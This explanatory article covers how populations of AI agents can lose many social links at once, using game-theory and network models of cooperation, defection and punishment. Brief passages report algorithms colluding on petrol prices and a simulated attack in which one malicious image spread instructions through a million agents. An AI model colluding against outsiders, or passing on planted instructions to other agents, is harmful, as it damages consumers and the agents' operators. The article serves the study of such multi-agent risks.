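# Preventing the mass loss of social links in populations of AI agents

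## What a social link between agents is, and how many can be lost at once

An AI agent is a program that works towards a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions, such as searching, sending messages, running code or buying things. Most agents today run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines a multi-agent system as several agents that operate together and can affect what the others do or know. Agents in such a system may deal repeatedly with the same partners, human or artificial, and some of what they do for one another depends on those relationships lasting. If many of these relationships disappeared in a short time, the work that depends on them would stop.

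Researchers describe a population of AI agents as a network, with a point for each party and a line for each link. A link is an ongoing relationship between two parties that can and will deal with each other again. One of the parties may be a person. Two agents that have each other's addresses but never write have no link, and neither do a buyer and a seller who meet only once. Engineers often use "link" more loosely, for any channel through which one agent's behaviour can come to depend on another's.

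A group of agents is connected if every member can reach every other by following links, either directly or through other members. The largest such group in a network is its largest connected component. Its size matters because information, goods or help can travel only along links, so agents in the component can't exchange them with agents outside it.

An agent's links and its behaviour also affect each other. *Social Theory Should Be a Structural Prior for Agentic AI* (Ng, Cruickshank and colleagues, 2026) models agent populations as systems in which the information agents produce, their influence on their neighbours and the pattern of who interacts with whom evolve together. An agent that behaves badly loses partners, and losing partners may change how an agent behaves.

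### Cooperation can fail while every link survives

The conduct that matters most here arises in a social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by not cooperating, though all do better if all cooperate. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two agents each choose to cooperate or to defect, without seeing the other's choice, and earn points as follows (the agent's own points first, its partner's second):

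| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent scores more by defecting, whatever its partner does. It gets 5 points instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. But if both agents defect for this reason, each gets 1 point, when each could have had 3 by cooperating.

Cooperation and the network often break down together, but one can happen without the other. Suppose twelve agents are split into two groups of six. Every agent is linked to every other agent in its group, which makes 15 links per group, and a single bridge link joins the groups, for a total of 31. All twelve agents cooperate.

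Suppose all twelve agents switch to defecting but keep dealing with one another because they have no other partners. Each pair's joint earnings per round fall from 6 points to 2. This is cooperation collapse without the loss of any of the 31 links.

Suppose instead that all the agents keep cooperating but let most of their links lapse, until each group is a line of six and the bridge still joins the two lines. Only 11 links remain, so 65% have gone. The population has not fragmented, because a path still connects every pair of agents, but losing any one of the remaining links would split it.

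Fragmentation, the break-up of a connected network into separate pieces, requires the loss of at least one link or member, and one can be enough. If only the bridge is lost, the network loses 1 of its 31 links, about 3%, but its largest component shrinks from twelve agents to six. The number of surviving links is therefore a poor guide to whether the network is still connected. A study that counts only cooperative choices gives no basis for saying how many links survived.

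Some links should end. An agent that keeps cooperating with a constant defector earns 0 points a round, when it could earn 3 with a cooperative partner. The ability to leave also deters defection before anyone uses it. Suppose a partner will leave for good after one defection, the defector will find nobody else, and after each round there is a probability *p* of another. Steady cooperation then earns 3/(1 − *p*) points on average, against 5 for a single defection, so cooperation earns more whenever *p* is above 0.4. But if the defector can move straight on to new partners who don't know its past, it can earn 5 every round, and the threat of leaving no longer deters it. This explains the interest in ostracism, where a whole group refuses to deal with a defector, and in forgiveness, which later lets the defector back in. The aim of prevention has to be narrower than keeping every link alive,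 because defectors could exploit their partners indefinitely if no link ever ended.

### Where mass link loss fits among multi-agent risks

Cooperative AI, the research field closest to the question, studies how AI systems can solve cooperation problems with one another and with people. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) is the field's most comprehensive survey of what can go wrong. It was written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds such research, and sorts failures by the agents' goals and by what their designers want from them.

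Miscoordination is the failure of agents with the same goal to work together. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, now a very old model, on American driving rules and another on Indian ones. The two sets of rules require drivers to pull over to opposite sides for an ambulance. The pair failed to clear the road in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. Conflict, which they define broadly, is the failure of agents with different goals to cooperate, and it includes social dilemmas. Their example is GovSim, a set of simulations in which language models share a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced models in that 2024 test kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants. For example, pricing algorithms at German petrol stations raised margins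 by 28% in places with two competitors.

Mass link loss is not on this list and does not fit neatly under any one heading. It can follow from conflict, when exploited agents leave, or from miscoordination, when well-meaning partners cannot make their dealings work. With collusion, cutting links may instead be the remedy, and a safeguard that makes links durable may also make a cartel durable.

The taxonomy is more useful for its causes. Hammond and colleagues name seven risk factors, two of which bear directly on links. One is network effects, where a minor change in the agents, or in who is connected to whom, dramatically changes the behaviour of the whole group. For instance, agents might come to prefer AI partners to human ones, or a developer's update might accidentally disconnect a vast number of downstream agents. They also warn that a small number of underlying models may come to power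 most agents, which would then share the same faults. The other factor is destabilising dynamics, which includes feedback loops among systems that adapt to one another. Their example is the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that trading algorithms contributed to the crash but did not cause it. Because the crash was a collapse of prices rather than links, it is mainly evidence that automated parties can do a lot of damage before a person has time to react.

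Most of these dynamics had not yet emerged by February 2025, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement that month, *New Report*. The foundation still treats them as open problems. *The Science of Agent Networks*, also from the foundation, says it wants to fund research that includes ways to test how prone agent networks are to cascading failures and models that predict when these networks become volatile.

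### Three routes to mass loss

Many links can be lost because many parties separately let them lapse. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) describes something like this among AI agents. The researchers placed fifty agents, each with a written persona and its own memory, in a small online world with a public feed, private messages and group workspaces, and gave them no task. They ran the same world ten times and checked each hour which pairs were in contact.

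Nearly every agent talked to others in the first hours, but contact then fell to a low, steady level in all ten runs. A pair that had been talking for fewer than seven hours in a row had a probability of about 0.57 of falling silent in the next hour. Once silent, it had a probability of only 0.014 an hour of resuming, which implies an average wait of about 70 hours, longer than the 65 hours over which the runs can be compared. The few pairs that reached seven hours had a probability of 0.81 of still talking in the next hour.

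Most of these contacts, though, probably never became standing relationships. The agents also had nothing at stake, so they did not separate because of defection. Agents running on Gemini 3.8 Flash or GLM-4.5-Air kept more lasting partners than those on the main model, Qwen3.5, so the rate of loss also depends on the model. Still, the experiment shows that a population can lose most of its contacts without any shock. The human-to-AI version is ordinary churn. For example, ten thousand people might start using an AI language tutor in January, and most might stop by March, independently of one another.

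In a cascade, by contrast, one loss causes the next. Suppose an agent that supplies price data shuts down. Three forecasting agents that relied on it start missing deadlines, so their clients drop them and then let down their own customers. There is evidence that harm can spread quickly between agents. Hammond and colleagues describe a simulated network of up to a million agents in which one malicious image set off instructions that spread through routine exchanges, in a number of steps that grew only with the logarithm of the population. If the number of infected agents doubles at each step, for example, twenty steps reach a million. Such an attack would become a cascade of lost links if healthy agents responded by cutting off infected ones, and perhaps everyone who had dealt with them.

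People can also leave an AI in a cascade. For example, a sports club of thirty members might use an AI assistant to arrange matches. One member will keep using it only while all 29 others do, another only while at least 28 others do, and so on down to a member who needs just one other user. If the thirtieth member quits for any reason, the rest follow one by one, even though a survey the day before would have found all thirty content with the assistant.

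In common-cause loss, many links are lost together because they all depend on one thing that fails or changes. This needs neither disaffection nor contagion. Moltbook, a social network whose members are all AI agents, was designed with such a dependency. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) explains that each agent fetched the same instruction file from Moltbook's server every thirty minutes and followed it. After the platform redesigned that file at the start of March 2026, the daily number of posts halved. The paper measured posts, not links, but an edit that halves a whole population's activity could also cut many links. Faults in a shared service could do so too. On December 4, 2026, OpenAI's *Elevated error rates in the Agents API* (2026) reported trouble in a service that outside developers' agents share. The first notice gave neither the cause nor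 the number of agents affected.

For people, the clearest recent case came on September 3, 2026, when ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages at once. *Global AI Blackout* (Tiwari, 2026) reported more than 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT alone in the United States and 2,800 in India. Each outage was a common cause of interrupted links for that provider's users. It is unknown whether the three outages shared an underlying fault, and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* noted that the providers had identified none. Outages only suspend links, but links are lost permanently when a provider retires a model or closes a service.

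The routes call for different remedies. Making agents slower to drop a partner doesn't help when a server fails, and users who have lost interest will still leave if there is a backup server. In principle, an investigator can identify the route from the timing of the losses, since a common cause breaks links everywhere at once, a cascade spreads from neighbour to neighbour, and separate decisions produce scattered losses. In practice, one route can set off another, as when an outage sends a few users elsewhere and their contacts follow.

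### Measuring a loss

The simplest measure is the share of links lost. If *E*₀ is the set of links before an event and *E*ₜ the set at a later time *t*, the share is

1 − |*E*₀ ∩ *E*ₜ| / |*E*₀|,

that is, one minus the fraction of the original links that still exist. It has to follow particular links. A population that had 31 links before and has 31 afterwards may have kept all of them or replaced every one, and the bare total cannot distinguish the two.

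The usual measure of fragmentation is the number of agents in the largest component divided by the size of the population. The divisor should be the original population, because dividing by the survivors hides the loss of agents. If six of twelve agents vanish and the other six stay connected, dividing by the survivors gives 100%, while dividing by the original twelve gives 50%. It also helps to compare the largest component's size with what chance would produce. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) reports that Moltbook's largest component was about as big as expected in a random network whose agents had the same numbers of partners, so its size alone is no sign of special cohesion.

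Time to recover is how long either figure takes to return to a chosen level, such as 90% of its earlier value. It matters whether the old links resumed or new ones replaced them. After an outage, mostly the same people go back to the same assistant, but the silent pairs that Alisch and colleagues followed rarely resumed contact.

All of these figures depend on how long a silence must last before a link counts as dead. Alisch and colleagues used one-hour time steps, and Zerhoudi and colleagues treated an agent as gone after two days. By either measure, a link to a business partner who writes once a month would count as dead between messages.

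### What researchers have measured in deployed systems

The closest thing to a census of standing links between deployed agents comes from the Pilot Protocol, a network on which two agents can exchange messages only after both agree to it. *Emergent Social Structures in Autonomous AI Agent Networks* (Calin, 2026), apparently written by the protocol's own developer, reports 626 agents and 1,567 links on February 11, 2026. The largest connected component held 412 agents (65.8%), and 66 agents had no links. The five best-connected agents accounted for 137 links, so the failure of fewer than 1% of the agents could remove nearly 9% of the links. But a single snapshot can't show how many links are lost over time. Encryption also hides whether linked agents ever exchanged messages, so the count shows only which agents can communicate.

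Moltbook, by contrast, has a record over time but hardly any links. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.7% of the 53,809 agents that had posted or commented at least five times had gone quiet before the last two days of a 40-day record. This was a huge loss of members, but it is much less clear that it was a huge loss of links, because only 3.3% of the interactions between pairs went both ways. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) puts the mutual share at 12.9%, so the figure varies with the data and the method, but on either count most agents were commenting at others that never answered. The agents also kept no lasting memory between sessions, so it is doubtful that they could have had standing relationships.

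Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that AI agent societies in the full sense do not exist yet, because chatbots serve billions of people but form no lasting relationships with one another. If they are right, most of the links that could be lost in large numbers today are between people and AI systems, and the mass loss of links between agents is a future problem to prepare for.

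None of these studies followed a fixed set of links between deployed agents through a shock, counted the ones that broke and timed the recovery. Accounts of how a whole network fragments come only from theory, in particular from *Prosperity is associated with instability in dynamical networks* (Cavaliere, Sedwards and colleagues, 2011), which models networks that form and fragment as their members imitate one another.

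## Models of imitation: networks that grow, fall apart and form again

In the model of Cavaliere and colleagues, members join a network, copy whoever is doing well, and leave at random. These rules are enough to make a dense network form, break up and form again, without any outside shock and without any member deciding to end a link.

### How a newcomer joins

The population has a fixed size *N*, which is 100 in the main simulations. Each member is either a cooperator or a defector and treats all its neighbours (the members it has links with) alike. A cooperator gives each neighbour a benefit *b* and loses *c* per neighbour. A defector does neither. So a cooperator with *m* cooperating and *d* defecting neighbours earns *m*(*b* − *c*) − *dc*, while a defector with the same neighbours earns *mb*.

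Each step then has four parts:

1. A newcomer picks a role model. Its chance of picking a given member is proportional to (1 + δ) raised to the power of that member's payoff, so δ (the strength of selection) sets how strongly success attracts imitators.
2. The newcomer copies the role model's strategy. Very rarely, one time in 10,000, it adopts the opposite strategy instead, which counts as a mutation.
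3. It forms a link with the role model with probability *p*, and with each of the role model's neighbours with probability *q*.
4. A random member leaves, however well it was doing, and all its links go with it.

### Why the network breaks up last

Cavaliere and colleagues ran the model for 100 million steps at a time and recorded the number of cooperators, the average number of links and the size of the largest component. With *b* three times *c*, *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.85, the population cooperates most of the time, in a dense network. Occasionally a mutant defector enters and its imitators take over, but the network disintegrates only after the takeover is complete.

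Defectors spread because they avoid the cost *c* on every link, so a defector earns more than a cooperator would with the same neighbours. It also lowers the earnings of neighbouring cooperators. Newcomers therefore pick defectors as role models more and more often.

The network lasts for a while after cooperation ends because of the way it replaces its links. Members leave at random, so each departure removes an average number of links, and the newcomer has to bring at least as many to keep the network as dense as it was. If the average is 20, a newcomer who copies an average member gets only 0.6 + 0.85 × 20 = 17.6 links. Role models must therefore have about 22.8 links on average to keep the network's average at 20. They can when there are enough cooperators, because members with more links tend to earn more and so attract more imitators. Once everyone defects, every payoff is zero, and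 newcomers are as likely to copy a member with few links as one with many. The network then loses 2.4 links, on average, with the first replacement, and keeps thinning until members have about four each. It thins unevenly, because two members have a link only if newcomers have copied it all the way down from a common ancestor. The remaining links therefore tend to form clusters of close relatives, with few or no links between clusters.

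The share of original links lost, the simplest measure of mass loss, is the same during such a collapse as at other times. A link survives a step unless one of the two agents it connects leaves, so in a population of 100 its chance of surviving is about 98%. After 100 steps, about 13% of the original links are left. The network collapses because too few new links form. Making agents slower to drop their partners would not help, since agents in the model never drop partners.

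Recovery begins slowly because a lone cooperator among defectors earns no more than anyone else, and less than any defector it is linked to. But a newcomer may happen to copy it, and if the two form a link, they earn more than defectors linked only to other defectors. More newcomers then copy the pair, and the largest component grows as the number of cooperators rises. *p* has to be above zero because the first pair would be very unlikely to form if newcomers never linked to their role models.

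### Why the prosperous networks are the unstable ones

A defector's advantage over a cooperator in the same position is *c* times the number of neighbours, so it grows with the density of the network. If *c* = 1 and δ = 0.01, the defector is 4% more likely than the cooperator to become a role model when each has four neighbours, and 35% more likely when each has thirty. In a dense network, the defector's imitators can also reach almost everybody. If the population consists of separate groups, these imitators can exploit only their own group, whose members soon earn nothing, and newcomers turn to groups that still cooperate.

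Cavaliere and colleagues show the trade-off by varying *q* while keeping *p* at 0.6 and *b* at three times *c*. At *q* = 0.6, the cooperators form many isolated groups, and switches between all-cooperator and all-defector populations are about a hundred times rarer than at *q* = 0.75. But the members have few links, so they earn little from cooperating. The population's total earnings over time are highest close to the value of *q* at which switches are most frequent. An operator could prevent mass link loss in this model by keeping the population in small groups, but would give up much of the benefit that links provide.

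When *q* is close to 1, even defectors form well-connected networks. Cooperation then collapses but the links survive, though they are worth very little. The average number of links is therefore a poor guide to cooperation and earnings. In the simulations, the same average can occur with three different combinations of the two.

There is also a mathematical result, for the case in which payoffs have only a slight influence on the choice of role model (weak selection). Cooperators then make up more than half the population, averaged over time, if

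*b*/*c* > (1 − *Ḡ*) / (*G* − *Ḡ*).

Here *G* is the probability that two linked members have the same strategy, and *Ḡ* is, roughly, the same probability for two random members. Cooperation needs linked members to be more alike than random ones, so that the benefits go mostly to other cooperators. If everyone has links with everyone, the two probabilities are almost equal, the denominator is close to zero and no realistic benefit is large enough. For a large population with rare mutations, Cavaliere and colleagues worked the condition out as

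*b*/*c* > (3 + 3*v* + *v*²) / (2*v* + *v*²), where *v* = *N*(1 − *q*).

The quantity *v* is small when newcomers copy nearly all of a role model's links. The probability *p* drops out altogether. A population of 100 is not really large, but it will do as an illustration, and the paper's longer formula for populations of any size gives similar values:

| *q* | *v* | *b*/*c* must exceed (large population) | *b*/*c* must exceed (exactly 100 members) |
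|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 15 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| 0.98 | 2 | 1.63 | 1.65 |
| 0.995 | 0.5 | 3.80 | 3.96 |

So a small surplus of benefit over cost is enough until newcomers copy almost everything, and then the requirement shoots up.

The settings in the table are not necessarily safe, because cooperators can be in the majority on average and still lose everything from time to time. With *b*/*c* = 3, the large-population condition holds up to a *q* of about 0.993, but in the simulations, where payoffs matter more, switches are already frequent at 0.75. The weak-selection formula also leaves out the tendency of cooperators to cluster, so it predicts that earnings rise steadily with *q* and misses the peak that appears in the simulations. Cavaliere and colleagues acknowledge that the theory does not completely describe what they observed.

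### Warning signs

In *Detecting the Collapse of Cooperation in Evolving Networks*, Cavaliere, Yang and colleagues (2016) tested whether an observer could see a collapse coming, using the same model with the mutations switched off. They let a network of cooperators settle for 1,000 steps, added one defector, and waited until the defectors had either died out or taken over. They repeated this 20,000 times for each value of *q*. Cooperation survived over a wide range of *q*, but past a threshold the chance of a takeover rose steeply. The threshold came earlier when success attracted imitators more strongly.

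As *q* approached the threshold, the population took longer to get rid of defectors, and their numbers peaked higher. Slow recovery from small disturbances is a known warning sign of abrupt change in other systems, such as laboratory populations of yeast. The average number of links also rose, so the network would have looked healthiest as the danger grew to an operator who watched only the link count. When selection was weak, the link count gave a reliable warning only close to the collapse.

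Cooperation was harder to restore than to lose. A single cooperator placed among defectors was not certain to take over at any value of *q*, and restoring cooperation reliably took several at once. In the original model, cooperation keeps returning because mutation keeps supplying new cooperators, but a real population may have no such supply. If the result carries over, an operator trying to rebuild a failed population should introduce several cooperative agents at once.

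The warning signs are hard to use in practice because the observer has to know who is defecting, which the researchers call a daunting task in real communities. The operator of an agent platform with full logs is better placed to do this than a biologist studying a colony of bacteria. The operator could in principle also release a harmless test defector occasionally and measure how long its removal takes. But interpreting that time as a warning sign assumes that the population works roughly as the model does.

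### When cooperation leads to too many links

In the work above, *p* and *q* stay fixed. *Collapse and rescue of cooperation in evolving dynamic networks* (Akçay, 2018) lets the linking probabilities change along with behaviour. In this model, a newborn always links to its parent. It also links to each of the parent's contacts with one probability (social inheritance) and to each remaining member of the population with another (random linking). When both probabilities were fixed, cooperation lasted only if random linking was rare, because frequent random linking stopped cooperators from interacting mainly with each other.

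Then Akçay made the two probabilities heritable and ran the simulation 200 times, starting with very little random linking. Cooperation quickly became common. But where nearly everyone cooperates, a link with almost anybody is worth having, so the members who linked indiscriminately had the most offspring. Random linking spread until the population was too mixed to sustain cooperation, and it kept rising even after cooperation collapsed. Akçay tracked cooperation and linking habits, not the loss of particular links, and the result is closer to an excess of links than to a mass loss of them.

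Charging for links can stop this. When every link carried an ongoing charge, members had less reason to collect links, random linking stayed low and cooperation survived. However, raising the benefit of cooperation could make cooperation rarer, because it also raised the temptation to link with everyone, and a higher charge was then needed to limit linking. The charge could also outweigh the gains from extra cooperation. With a total benefit of 2 per cooperator, a charge of 0.4 per link produced more cooperation than no charge, but lower average fitness.

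More seriously, the remedy depends on the kind of help that members give. In Akçay's model, cooperators divide a fixed amount of help among their partners, so each partner gets less when there are more of them. Akçay found that link costs did not rescue cooperation in the game that Cavaliere and colleagues use, where every partner gets the full benefit *b*. Cooperation is worthwhile in that game only if a link with a cooperator is worth more than the link cost and the cost of cooperating combined, so members keep adding links until cooperation collapses.

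AI agents could be in either situation. An agent that spends a limited computing budget on its partners' problems has to divide its help among them, and a fee per link might protect it. An agent that sends the same data feed to every subscriber is closer to the second situation, especially if each subscriber adds to its costs, and it is doubtful that a fee would protect it. Akçay also found that when social inheritance was held at a high level and links carried a fee, cooperation survived and average payoffs were high, because a lineage that made random links passed them on and kept paying for them. Linking among AI agents might therefore also be restrained by charging a small fee and having existing partners make introductions, instead of using an open directory where anyone can contact anyone.

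Akçay also found that cooperation has little effect on the shape of the network when selection is weak and linking habits are fixed. In the model of Cavaliere and colleagues, the network breaks up dramatically only when payoffs strongly influence newcomers.

### Cutting bad links quickly

Members in these models do not react to bad partners. When they can, the outcome may be very different, as Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006) showed with a population of 1,000 in *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties*. A member is satisfied with a link if the partner cooperates. If the partner defects, the member may try to move the link to one of the partner's other neighbours. This is a sensible place to look for a cooperator, since defectors seek out cooperators too. If the partner wants to keep the link, whichever of the two has the higher payoff is more likely to get its way.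 Members also imitate neighbours who earn more.

The outcome depends on *W*, the speed of rewiring relative to the speed of imitation. With 30 links per member and a benefit of twice the cost, cooperators died out when *W* was low. Above a critical value of about 4, or four chances to change a link for every chance to change strategy, cooperators eliminated the defectors. Santos and colleagues cite an earlier result that, on a fixed network, cooperation would need a benefit more than 30 times the cost. The critical value of *W* rises with the number of links per member, because there are more bad links to move.

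This is good evidence, within the model, that fast rewiring can protect cooperation, but no evidence that it prevents mass link loss, because the rules exclude such a loss. Every link that ends is replaced by a new one, so the total never changes, whereas a real agent that leaves a defector may find no new partner. The rules also keep the network in one piece by preventing members from losing their only link.

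Akçay doubts that the protection would last. Santos and colleagues fix the readiness to leave defectors in advance, but in a population of cooperators there is hardly anyone to leave, so nothing maintains that readiness. It should fade, and defectors could then return. In *The evolution of prompt reaction to adverse ties* (2008), Van Segbroeck, Santos and colleagues had already let each member's readiness to rewire evolve, and their results partly support this concern. Quick reactions spread strongly among cooperators only when the temptation to defect was at a level where either cooperators or defectors could win. When cooperation won easily, the mix of quick and slow members hardly changed. Van Segbroeck and colleagues looked at the mix only at the moment when all members had come to share one strategy, so their results don't show how it would change during a long period of cooperation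 afterwards.

Rewiring can also leave a population dependent on a few members. *Cooperation and emergence of role differentiation in the dynamics of social networks* (Eguíluz, San Miguel and colleagues, 2005) describes a model in which each of 10,000 members copies its best-earning neighbour. A member that copies a defector may also replace its link to that defector with one to a random stranger. In the runs that settled into a stable cooperative state, more than 90% of members cooperated, in a hierarchy headed by a few cooperators with very many links. When the researchers forced the top cooperator to defect, its imitators defected, then their imitators did, and defection spread through most of the network before cooperation recovered. The number of links stayed constant here too, but if members could drop partners without replacing them, the cascade of defection might well become a cascade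 of lost links. Recovery isn't guaranteed. For one setting, 6% of runs with 10,000 members got stuck in universal defection, compared with 80% of runs with 1,000.

### Newcomers that use judgement

Two later versions of the model from Cavaliere and colleagues add a little reasoning to imitation. In *Information Cascades and the Collapse of Cooperation* (Yang, Csikász-Nagy and colleagues, 2020), a newcomer still copies a role model's strategy, but it also gets an unreliable signal about whether each possible partner cooperates, and it can be more or less strict in acting on that signal. When selection was weak, cooperation did best if newcomers linked freely and accepted some defectors by mistake. When selection was strong, it did best if they were cautious, because each mistaken link gave a defector more chance to attract imitators.

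Yang and colleagues then let newcomers see how many links each possible partner already had, which made things worse. When a defector had attracted a few links by mistake, newcomers took its popularity as a recommendation and repeated the mistake. The damage was greatest when selection was strong and newcomers gave popularity more weight than their own signal. A platform that ranks agents by their number of partners could lead to the same error.

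Miles and Cavaliere (2022), in *Cooperation dynamics in dynamical networks with history-based decisions*, tested past decisions as an alternative guide to popularity by giving newcomers a record of whom the last 10 to 50 arrivals had accepted and rejected. Populations often became more stable, with fewer switches between cooperation and defection, but they were also more fragmented and less prosperous. Under one rule that put the record first, there was no sharp collapse at any level of caution, but cooperators made up only about half the population. The trade-off between stability and connection therefore also appears when newcomers have a crude reputation system. An important limitation of this system is that it records what others decided about an agent but not what the agent did.

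### What carries over to agents that reason

Imitation is a realistic description of some agent populations. An operator who sets up a new agent by cloning a successful one, including its instructions and list of contacts, follows the rule of Cavaliere and colleagues almost exactly, however well the new agent reasons afterwards. If the operator judges success by earnings alone, a defector that exploits its partners is an attractive agent to copy. The model is most relevant in this situation, and a simple precaution is to check how an agent treats its partners before copying it.

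Once it is running, a language-model agent can cooperate with one partner and defect on another, remember what each has done, and work out that a network of defectors will soon be worth nothing to anyone. These abilities could prevent the collapses described here, but reasoning can also speed them up. In the model, defection spreads as members are replaced one at a time, whereas a hundred agents that run on the same language model might all conclude on the same day that defecting is to their advantage. Because turnover in the model is slow, there is a delay between the spread of defection and the break-up of the network, which would give an operator time to act. That delay might disappear if agents can cut links at once.

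The evidence from living things is mixed. Cavaliere and colleagues point to bacteria that build a shared film with a sticky substance. Some mutants don't make the substance. They spread through the film and break it up, and the remaining cooperators can rebuild it. Models of imitation suit bacteria because bacteria pass on their behaviour by copying. Similar models have done less well with people. *Know Thy Neighbor* describes laboratory tests of the prediction that the structure of a fixed network can sustain cooperation, and calls their results surprising. Experiments in which people can choose their partners are a fairer comparison for models with rewiring.

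The particular values, such as a *q* of 0.6 or a rewiring speed of 4, should therefore not guide the design of any real system. The mechanisms are more useful, because a designer can watch for newcomers who arrive with too few links, or for a link count that rises while defectors take longer to disappear. Another limitation is that the models' members leave a partner by a fixed rule, if they can leave at all. A reasoning agent would have to choose whether to leave, and could consider how its other partners would respond.

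## Models of strategic agents: ending a link without setting off others

Game theorists study strategic agents, which predict how others will respond to their actions and choose whatever benefits them most over time. A strategic agent cooperates with a partner if it would lose more from being punished for defecting than it would gain by defecting. The easiest way to make the punishment heavier is to have more agents take part. But every agent that takes part stops cooperating with somebody, so a heavier punishment can also do more damage once someone sets it off.

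The smallest punishment of this kind is grim trigger, in which an agent cooperates until its partner defects, and then defects on that partner forever. In the first section's example, where the injured partner left for good, cooperation earned more than defection if the probability of another round, written here as δ, was above 0.4. (In the previous section, δ stood for the strength of selection.) Under grim trigger, the defector still earns 1 point a round after the 5 points from its first defection, so the threshold rises to 0.5.

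Under grim trigger, an offence ruins only the relationship in which it occurs. But the threat of losing that relationship is weak between agents who seldom deal with each other, because they have little future business to lose. Such agents can cooperate only if third parties help punish offenders.

### Punishment that spreads

Kandori (1992) showed in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* that a community can sustain cooperation even if each member knows only what has happened to itself. The members meet in random pairs, play one round of the prisoner's dilemma, and move on to new partners. They can't recognise anyone or observe other pairs. This setting has no standing links, so only cooperation can collapse.

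Kandori's strategy, called contagious punishment, is grim trigger applied to everybody. An agent cooperates until it meets a defection, and from then on defects on every partner, guilty or not. In a population of 100, the first defector causes its partner to start defecting, the two of them cause about two more to defect in the next round, and the number keeps nearly doubling at first. Defection reaches about half the population after six rounds and almost everyone after nine. The original defector gains once and soon meets only defectors. Because defection spreads so fast, a much larger population needs only slightly more patient members. The survey *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) gives the condition that (1 − δ) log *N* be small, where *N* is the number of members.

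It is less clear that agents would carry out the threat. An agent whose partner defects in the first round knows that at most one other agent has started defecting, and that nearly all its next partners will cooperate. If it defects on them, it gains a little now but speeds up a collapse that will hurt it later, so a patient agent may prefer to accept the loss and keep cooperating.

If payoffs are scaled so that mutual cooperation earns 1 and mutual defection 0, a defector earns 1 + *g* against a cooperator, who loses *l*. (The first section's table has *g* = 1 and *l* = 0.5.) Kandori's solution requires *l* to be large enough that agents switch to defecting because cooperating is too risky in a population that may contain defectors. But Pei (2023) points out in *Lecture 16*, from a course on repeated games, that the required *l* becomes implausibly large as the population grows. The scheme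 is also fragile, because one defection, even an accidental one, permanently ends cooperation throughout the population.

### Punishment that stops

Ellison (1994) addressed both problems in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* by adding amnesties. After each round, every agent sees the same random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below a threshold *q*, the agents who were punishing continue, and anyone who has just met a defection joins them. If it is above *q*, all agents return to cooperation at the same time, including the one who defected first. Kandori's scheme is the case *q* = 1, where there is never an amnesty.

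A milder punishment is easier to enforce because agents are more willing to carry it out. The punishment must be severe enough (a high *q*) to deter an agent that has seen no defection from starting a collapse, but mild enough (a low *q*) that an agent that has seen one will pass it on, since its only reason to hold back would be to slow the collapse. Ellison proved that both requirements can be met if agents are patient. Each new defector does less additional harm than the one before, because more of the agents it meets are already defecting. So if *q* is set where an agent is indifferent between starting a collapse and not starting one, it will prefer joining a collapse that has already begun to holding back.

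For 100 agents with the payoffs in the first section, the lowest δ at which permanent contagion deters defection is about 0.89, by a rough calculation. Ellison's *q* is that figure divided by the actual δ. If δ is 0.99, *q* is about 0.90, so each round has about a 0.10 probability of an amnesty. Cooperation still collapses widely, but it returns when the punishment ends, after about nine rounds on average.

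An agent platform could easily broadcast a common random number. Ellison also showed that patient agents do not need one if they treat the rounds as several interleaved games. With ten such games, a defection in round 3 affects only rounds 13, 23, 33 and so on. But punishment within each game never ends. Pei notes that if agents make occasional errors, cooperation eventually breaks down in every game, although very patient agents who rarely err still earn nearly as much as they would with full cooperation.

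### Honest failures and permanent defectors

Ellison's amnesties work despite errors only if errors are rare in the population as a whole. Suppose each of 100 agents defects by mistake once in 1,000 rounds. An error then occurs every ten rounds on average, about as often as an amnesty, and the population spends roughly half its time in some stage of a collapse. A population of 10,000 agents with the same individual error rate would almost always be in one. In Wolitzky's formal statement of this point, the result holds for a fixed population as the error rate shrinks, but not if the expected number of errors per round stays the same.

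Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2024) studied larger amounts of noise in *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes*. In their model, a deal between two cooperators succeeds with probability *s*, and a deal in which either defects always fails. Each agent sees its partner's record of successes and failures but not the reasons for them. After a failure, a cooperator becomes a permanent defector with some probability, which the designer can choose, and newcomers who start as cooperators replace agents who leave. With the best choice of that probability and long enough lives, the share of meetings in which both cooperate is μ², where

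μ = (1 + *g*)/2 + √( ((1 + *g*)/2)² − *g*/*s* ).

If *s* is below 4*g*/(1 + *g*)², there is no cooperation at all. The formula gives these values:

| Chance that an honest deal succeeds (*s*) | Cooperative meetings, *g* = 0.2 | Cooperative meetings, *g* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 97% | 88% |
| 0.90 | 94% | 69% |
| 0.80 | 87% | none |
| 0.60 | 58% | none |
| 0.50 | none | none |

Cooperation falls slowly at first and then vanishes abruptly. With *g* = 1, as in the first section's table, any noise rules out cooperation. These figures hold for a restricted class of strategies, in which two partners never settle for mutual defection when both would do better by cooperating.

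Fudenberg and Wolitzky compared this community with fixed pairs who deal only with each other. Noise turns some cooperators into defectors in both, but in the community those defectors also make deals with innocent partners fail, and some of those partners become defectors too. Cooperation therefore declines faster in the community as noise or the gain from defecting rises. They conclude that community punishment suits low-stakes dealings, such as exchanging advice, and that fixed partnerships are better when there is more to gain by cheating. AI agents often fail at tasks they honestly attempt, so treating every failed job as a betrayal could be dangerous in a large population of them.

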